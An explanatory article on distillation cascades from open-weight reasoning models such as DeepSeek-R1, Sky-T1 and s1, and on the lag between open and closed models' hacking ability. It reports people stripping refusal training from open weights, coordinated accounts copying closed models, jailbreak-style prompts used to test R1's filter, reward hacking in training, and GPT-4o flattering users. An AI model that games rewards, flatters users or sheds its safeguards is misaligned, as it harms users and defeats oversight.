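# Distillation cascades from open-weight reasoning models and the cyber lag

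## Open-weight models, reasoning traces and the cyber lag

A distillation cascade is a chain of training runs in which text from one AI model trains a second model, whose text can then train a third. Such chains became much easier to start in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The cyber lag is the time it takes a downloadable model to reach the same level of hacking ability as a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service. The two subjects are connected because a cascade can pass abilities from model to model without anyone's permission, and the main protections against hacking with AI work only on models that stay on their developers' servers.

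### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Nearly everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers. Users reach it through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back.

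The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model privately and send no data to its maker. Researchers can look inside it. Users can adapt it to a narrow task, and no company can change or retire their copy.

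That last advantage is also the main difficulty, since a developer cannot take back a published model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

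Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lasts a little better, but users can undo it with further training. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to remove these refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but notes that many users will lack the skill or motive to try.

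API controls are measures a developer can enforce because it runs the model on its own servers: filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, identity checks, account bans and hiding the model's reasoning. Once the weights are published, the developer can't enforce any of these controls on copies that other people run.

### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. A base model can continue almost any text plausibly. When it attempts a hard problem many times, most of its solutions are wrong, but sometimes one is correct.

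Reinforcement learning turns "sometimes" into "usually". Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method they used at DeepSeek. For each problem the model writes 16 attempts. A program then checks each attempt, comparing a final number with the known answer or running a piece of code against tests, and gives out rewards by fixed rules. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group by computing an "advantage":

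advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. No human writes down how to reason. Over thousands of steps, the attempts nonetheless grew longer, and the model began to check its results and backtrack from false starts.

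The step-by-step text before the final answer is the reasoning trace. Here is an invented one, for the question of what a jacket cost originally if it costs £68 after a 15 per cent discount:

> The discount is 15 per cent. 15 per cent of 68 is 10.20, so the old price was 78.20. Wait, the shop took the 15 per cent off the old price, and 68 is the new one. So 68 is 85 per cent of the old price. 68 divided by 0.85 is 80. To check, 15 per cent of 80 is 12, and 80 minus 12 is 68.

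The answer is £80. Someone who sees only the answer learns one fact about one jacket. The trace also contains a common mistake, the reason it is a mistake, the right method and a way to check the result, all of which can be used as training material.

Problems that a program can mark also make convenient benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Four of them come up constantly in work on open reasoning models:

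- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-problem paper for the strongest US high-school students, and every answer is a number.
- GPQA Diamond tests expert knowledge of chemistry, physics and biology; in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used people with PhDs as the human comparison.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, its makers update them frequently, which makes it less likely that a model met them in training.
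- Terminal-Bench has a model finish whole jobs in a command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a system; version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, each with tests that check the result, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

### Learning from a teacher's text

Distillation is the ordinary technique of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which complains that rivals copied the company's Claude models, calls distillation legitimate in general and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

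The usual form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a problem together with the teacher's trace, and training adjusts its weights to make each token of the trace more probable given the tokens before it. Training minimises the sum of −log *p* over the trace, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most where the teacher's text differs from what the student would have written, which in the jacket example might well be at the word "Wait".

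Reinforcement learning gives much less feedback than distillation. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens but receives only one grade, right or wrong, which doesn't show where the error was. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company that sells model training, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and distillation to watching a grandmaster's games. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how learning can also stall. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. A teacher that can solve the problem gets the student past that point.

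A student model trained on a teacher's outputs is like a beginner who learns chess by watching grandmasters, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training hasn't covered what comes next, and the errors compound over a long answer. Thinking Machines also cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

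One remedy is to let the student write the attempt and have the teacher grade every token by comparing the probabilities the two models assign. This is called on-policy distillation, and it can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. The team behind Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, started with a small model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but a developer who uses someone else's open-weight model as the teacher doesn't have to repeat that training. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which anyone with the teacher's weights can compute.

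A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to overtake it. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up cheaply, although a developer can distill first and then add reinforcement learning.

### Open teachers, closed teachers and the cascade

Using an open-weight model as a teacher requires no contact with its maker. A group downloads the weights, runs the model on its own or rented machines, and saves as many traces as it can afford. The maker has no requests to log and no account to ban. DeepSeek also permits distillation from R1. It released the model under the MIT licence and, in its announcement, invited readers to "distill & commercialize freely". It also allowed distillation from the outputs of its API.

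Closed models differ on each of these points. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw trace. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor an unedited trace for signs of manipulation. The company now calls the withheld text "protected reasoning", and its September 2026 report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, uses "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train another. A closed developer can also look for copying as it happens. One request for a carefully reasoned data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic describes tens of thousands of near-identical requests arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Its detection systems can pick out this pattern, which only the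 server's operator can see. These defences do not stop all copying, as both companies' reports show, but they make it slower and riskier than downloading open weights.

A cascade needs only three steps:

1. A laboratory publishes the weights of a reasoning model, A.
2. A university group has A write traces for 100,000 mathematics and programming problems, throws out those with wrong answers, and trains a smaller model, B, on the rest. It publishes B and the traces.
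3. A company that has never dealt with the laboratory has B write traces for problems in the company's own field, and trains a third model, C, on them.

If the laboratory takes down A's download page, B, C, the collected traces and every existing copy of A remain in circulation. This example is invented, but models are trained on other models' outputs fairly often. Thinking Machines trained the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of answers by the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024 after 400,000 prompts. This kind of training can also happen by accident. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have absorbed some of those models' knowledge indirectly, though they say they did not add such text on purpose.

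### Why the lag matters to defenders

A program that finds software flaws is equally useful for fixing them and for breaking in, so it matters who has it first. AISI calls the cyber lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months from its tests in mid-2026. Barry later estimated it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

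OpenAI has based a policy on this interval. In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay, OpenAI president Greg Brockman explains that the company had begun earlier that year to release its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, and that open-weight models had since followed a few months behind. By October, OpenAI was describing the window as a limited chance to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

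A few months is a short time to repair software, because fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, work out who owns the code, write a fix, test it and get it onto every machine that runs the software. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the company's search for weaknesses in its own systems, which involved more than 250 people. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but 37% of the findings were duplicates, and follow-up checks showed that some fixes engineers had approved were not running across all the company's machines. OpenAI is a wealthy company and was repairing systems it controls. Fixing software that runs on other people's computers takes longer, since each of them must also install the update.

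The lag gives defenders a head start only if API controls stop attackers from renting the strongest closed model on the day of its release. The controls, in turn, are useful only while open models lag behind, because otherwise attackers could download an equivalent model. The open-weight models of 2026 have made the possibility that the lag disappears worth taking seriously. It is unclear whether API controls still achieve anything if one open model codes as well as the best closed ones.

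Some experts think that restricting access already does more harm than good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams will watch and block them, when they can strip the safety training from an open model that is only a few months behind. On this view, limits on who may use closed models mostly restrict defenders. Saxe would still keep monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response on those models.

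A separate dispute concerns how much harm a capable open model does in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, and warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked. The evidence for that claim was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that Lambert thinks had reached the same threshold. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the claim, but admits to being nervous about it.

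## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of eight reasoning models. R1-Zero was an experiment in pure reinforcement learning, and R1 was the version for users. The other six were much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which DeepSeek had trained further on about 800,000 worked examples from R1's development. The release gave other groups a teacher model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al.) describes most of the method for training smaller models from it.

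### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero because the team suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template that required the model to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part, but gave no advice on how to reason.

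Two equally weighted rules determined the reward, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between its tags. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

Many developers use a second neural network to score a model's answers during training. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning problems because a model in long training tends to find answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained a model against a network that scored helpfulness, the score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

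Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each. Let A be an attempt's advantage, its reward compared with the rest of its group. The step changes the weights to raise the average, over all the attempts, of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × D

Here r is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clip(r) is r kept between two fixed limits, so that one lucky attempt can't change the model too much at once. D measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a reference copy, and the team set β, the weight of the penalty for drift, at just 0.001. The team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

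That run lasted 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, about twice the human entrants' average of 37.8%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its traces. "Wait" was nearly absent for the first 4,000 steps and spiked after step 8,000, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. However, they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and scores and lengths both jumped, so the higher limit may explain part of the spike.

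The method depended heavily on the base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist outside DeepSeek, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the right answer is already among a model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can move it to the top. DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models fit this account. Models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method started to work at 32 billion parameters and above.

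### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at reasoning, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, against 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model from the same base. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

The first stage, the "cold start", trained the base model to imitate a few thousand readable examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept those with a right answer and a clean format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The new traces used "I" where R1-Zero had tended to write "we". Guo and colleagues say the aim was mainly to please users. They add that the lively style comes from DeepSeek's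 engineering and could lead people to trust the model more than they should.

In the second stage, the team repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the right language. This kept the traces readable but slightly reduced performance.

In the third stage, rejection sampling, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and the team kept only the correct ones. These solutions and material on other subjects made up the 800,000 samples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on them, so the finished R1 learned from the first round of reinforcement learning only through text, as a distilled model does.

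The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning that ran for 1,700 steps. It mixed reasoning problems with general requests, and neural networks scored the answers to the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used those scores only in the final 400 steps to limit reward hacking.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage and called the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. In the table, ArenaHard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

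| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

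The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Most of the later work aimed to recover that loss and make the model more useful. R1 ended up less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME.

DeepSeek was running a small distillation cascade before it published any of these reasoning models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chat model V3 had learned some of its reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series. DeepSeek then used V3 to help rewrite and grade the training data for R1.

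### What went into the 800,000 samples

About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems with full traces. The team graded many of the answers using rules, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the rest by comparing them with reference answers. The team also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek reused part of V3's training data and added some software engineering examples. For certain tasks, V3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, but it didn't for simple messages such as "hello".

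The total was 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code make up roughly 92% of that text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on more than 3,000 times as much text. The student models had already been trained on most of their text before distillation, and the new text mainly taught them how to work through a problem.

The team collected the reasoning traces from the model at its Dev2 stage, after the first round of reinforcement learning, although people usually describe the students as distilled from the finished R1.

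### The training loss

For the six students DeepSeek used plain supervised fine-tuning on these samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. With x for the problem, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the teacher's text and p for the student's probabilities, the loss on one sample is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

and so on to the last token. Each term depends on the problem and on everything the teacher wrote up to that point.

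For the jacket that costs £68 after a 15 per cent discount, suppose the teacher's next three tokens are "68", "÷" and "0.85", while the student gives multiplication a higher probability than division. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Teacher's token | p before training | −log p | p after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
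| ÷ | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.82 | 0.198 |
| Loss | | 3.219 | | 1.913 |

Training raises the student's probability of writing these three tokens in a row from 4% (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) to about 15%. Most of the change is at the division sign. A model gives every candidate token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes up the score of the teacher's token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the student's current probability for that token. At the start of training, that strength is 0.9 for "÷" but only 0.2 for "0.85", which already has a probability of 0.8.

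The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is right. The student would imitate a wrong solution just as readily, so wrong solutions have to be filtered out beforehand. The formula also needs only the teacher's text, not its internal probabilities, which is why a DeepSeek model could teach Qwen and Llama models that split text into different tokens. Because the teacher's text is already complete, the student can process all of a trace's tokens in parallel, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to generate every attempt one token at a time.

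DeepSeek trained each student model for two or three passes over the data in batches of 64 samples, or about 12,600 updates per pass. The smallest model had the highest initial learning rate, 0.0001, which was five times that of the largest model.

### How the students scored

The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1*. The figures for o1-mini, a small closed reasoning model from OpenAI, come from the model card that DeepSeek published with R1's weights. The AIME score is the average over 64 attempts at each problem, and the "vote" column scores only the most common of the 64 answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. A Codeforces rating works like a chess rating, and R1's 2029 put it above 96.3% of human contestants.

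| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
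| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| o1-mini (closed) | 63.6 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The smallest distilled model, which can run on an ordinary laptop, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues call this superior to the best closed models, which is true only in mathematics and only against models that don't reason at length. The same distilled model got about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench, and its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn to check its algebra more easily than it can learn degree-level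 chemistry.

Scores mostly rose with model size, but they also depended on the starting model. The student based on Qwen2.5-32B matched the larger Llama student, which has more than twice as many parameters, on mathematics and code, but scored lower on GPQA Diamond. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three percentage points is less than one problem.

The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on every test except Codeforces. So on this kind of problem, an open model of modest size had caught up with a small closed reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released it.

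The students may have seen some test problems before, which is one reason for caution. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, and it had no control over what Alibaba and Meta had used for pretraining. The teacher's ability, at least, seems real, because R1 solved 75% of the problems on a 2025 AIME paper that came out after its training.

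Open models have since moved far beyond these results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the open reasoning models. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a month-long research campaign on computer models of cells could run largely on DeepSeek V4 Pro for $7,703 in total.

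### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

The students might have reached these scores without a teacher, since reinforcement learning had worked so well on DeepSeek-V3-Base. The team tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point for its best Qwen student. It trained the model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, again with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each.

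| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The reinforcement learning run still worked, bringing the model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% on AIME in the paper and 44.0% on DeepSeek's model card.

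Reinforcement learning gave the worse result and also took more computation than distillation. Over 10,000 steps, the model had to generate more than 5 million attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The distilled model was trained on about 800,000 finished solutions, going through them two or three times without generating any text itself. Those solutions probably included many that a 32-billion-parameter model would rarely find by itself.

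In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary instruction-following version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer Qwen model, so the gap isn't purely due to the method. The team chose the older model because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data couldn't contain traces from that generation of reasoning models. The older model's improvement is good evidence that small models can learn some reasoning without a teacher, though much less than they learn with one.

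This is strong evidence that distilling from a good teacher improves a small model with less compute than reinforcement learning does, but it comes from one main comparison, which used one reinforcement learning recipe. A better recipe might narrow the gap. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to produce the teacher.

None of the six distilled models beat R1 on any of the five benchmarks, so the results do not show that students can surpass their teachers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did equal R1 on AIME when each model's final answer was chosen by a vote over 64 answers. The 32-billion-parameter student was closer to Dev2, the version that wrote the reasoning traces. It scored 72.6% on AIME and 1691 on Codeforces, compared with Dev2's 74.0% and 1687, but was more than eight points behind Dev2 on GPQA Diamond.

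R1's own development contains a mild exception. Dev3 learned from Dev2's traces and scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME. But Dev3 was as large as its teacher and had extra training data, and the Dev2 solutions it learned from had all passed a check. Such selection can lift a student a little above its teacher's average, but it can't supply solutions to problems the teacher never solves. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond human ability may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. They also expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve their students substantially, but left that work to others.

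### What R1 cost

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed Nature version of the R1 paper. The company measured the cost in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
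|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The largest omission is the cost of training the base model, V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts at $5.576 million for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Turning V3 into a reasoning model therefore accounted for only about a twentieth of the combined cost. The V3 figure itself excludes earlier research and trial runs. For R1, the team also ran trials on a smaller model and abandoned two other methods, one that graded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible solutions as Go programs search through moves. The total doesn't include staff costs either. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the total was still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival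 models are thought to have cost. It also reports DeepSeek's denial that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

The table has no line for training the six students, but the cost can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For the 32-billion-parameter student, two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens would take roughly 1,100 to 1,700 GPU-hours if each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second. At DeepSeek's assumed price per GPU-hour, that is $2,300 to $3,400.

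A group that downloads R1 to continue the cascade pays only the smaller costs of traces and training a student, and nothing towards the $5.6 million or the $294,000. DeepSeek spent a little over a cent per sample on its fine-tuning data. Someone without the hardware to run R1 could instead have bought 4.3 billion tokens of output through DeepSeek's API for about $9,400, at the launch price of $2.19 per million, plus the cost of any discarded attempts. Several groups soon built public datasets from R1's traces, including OpenThoughts.

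### The licence and the missing filter

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, standard licence that lets people use, change and sell what it covers. The *DeepSeek-R1* model card explicitly allows derivative works "including, but not limited to, distillation for training other LLMs". The distilled models also carry some terms from the models they were built on. The four Qwen models came from versions under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the two Llama models came with Meta's own licences. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model on the site, according to Scientific American.

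Those downloads did not include the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter looks for risky keywords in a user's request and, if it finds any, has DeepSeek-V3 review the conversation and decide whether to withdraw the answer. Guo and colleagues tested the filter by combining questions about crime, violence, discrimination and other sensitive subjects with prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. The team advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter.

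## Sky-T1 and s1: reasoning models trained for under $500

Sky-T1 and the first version of s1 were trained on traces from models other than R1, although people often describe both as cheap copies of it. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Sky-T1 on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model released by Alibaba in November 2024. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) reported the result on 15 January, five days before DeepSeek published R1. The first version of s1 came out at the end of that month and was trained on traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model. Only its successor, s1.1, used R1's traces.

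Groups were already distilling open reasoning models before R1 came out, and R1 gave them a stronger teacher. s1 also shows that a closed model can start a cascade if it displays its reasoning. Google's API, unlike OpenAI's, returned the model's reasoning along with its answer, and the s1 team saved both as training text. The team published the traces, the code and the finished model. Anyone who trains on those files is using a closed Google model as a teacher without querying Google's API.

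### Sky-T1: 17,000 examples from an open teacher

NovaSky, the Berkeley group, gave its full recipe in its *Sky-T1* post. The group took problems with known answers and had QwQ write out solutions. GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, then rewrote the traces in a standard layout so that a program could find each answer. QwQ sometimes put its code solution in the middle of the text, so on APPS, a public set of programming problems, only about 25% of its solutions passed when the checker assumed that the last block of code was the answer. After the rewriting, more than 90% passed.

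The team kept a mathematics solution only if its answer exactly matched the known answer, and a program only if it passed the tests supplied with the problem. That left about 10,000 examples in mathematics, 5,000 in programming and 1,000 in science and puzzles. NovaSky gives the total as 17,000.

The team tried several mixtures of training data. Training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%, but adding programming problems from APPS lowered it to 36.7%. The team suspected that the two subjects need different kinds of reasoning. It added harder problems in both, and the score returned to 43.3%. The drop and the recovery were each two AIME problems and could be chance.

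For the final run, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, for three passes over the data. This took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The table gives NovaSky's results, with LiveCodeBench split by difficulty.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base) | Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (teacher) | o1-preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
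| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

NovaSky calls Sky-T1 "on par with o1-preview", OpenAI's first public reasoning model. The claim is fair for mathematics and most of the programming, although Sky-T1 leads on AIME by only one problem. It is wrong for science, where Sky-T1 scored 18 points below o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, despite gaining 11 points over its base model and passing its teacher.

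The size of the gains is also uncertain, because scores depend on how a group runs the test. The s1 team later reported 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 84.0% on MATH-500 for the same base model. By that measurement, Sky-T1 had not improved on MATH-500.

Smaller base models gained less from this kind of training. NovaSky first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly. Training a 14-billion-parameter coding model on the APPS problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.6% to 46.3%. The team also found that models below 32 billion parameters often repeated themselves.

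### How the s1 team chose 1,000 questions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to make a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from NuminaMATH, a large set of mathematics problems. They also assembled 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in interviews. Gemini wrote a trace and an answer for every question. The team then cut the collection down in three stages:

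1. For quality, it dropped questions on which the API had failed and those with formatting faults, which left 51,581.
2. For difficulty, it had two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt each question, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the answers. It removed every question that either model solved, which left 24,496.
3. For diversity, Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it. It favoured long traces, on the assumption that harder problems need more reasoning. Within a subject, the question with the longest trace was twice as likely to come up as the next longest, and so on down the list.

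The team took 384 of the final 1,000 examples directly from sources it trusted, skipping the last two selection stages. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the finished file contained mostly mathematics and science, along with 15 cryptic crossword clues.

Unlike DeepSeek and NovaSky, Muennighoff and colleagues did not require correct answers for s1. Claude judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions to be correct. The team accepted the errors because it wanted to capture the reasoning process.

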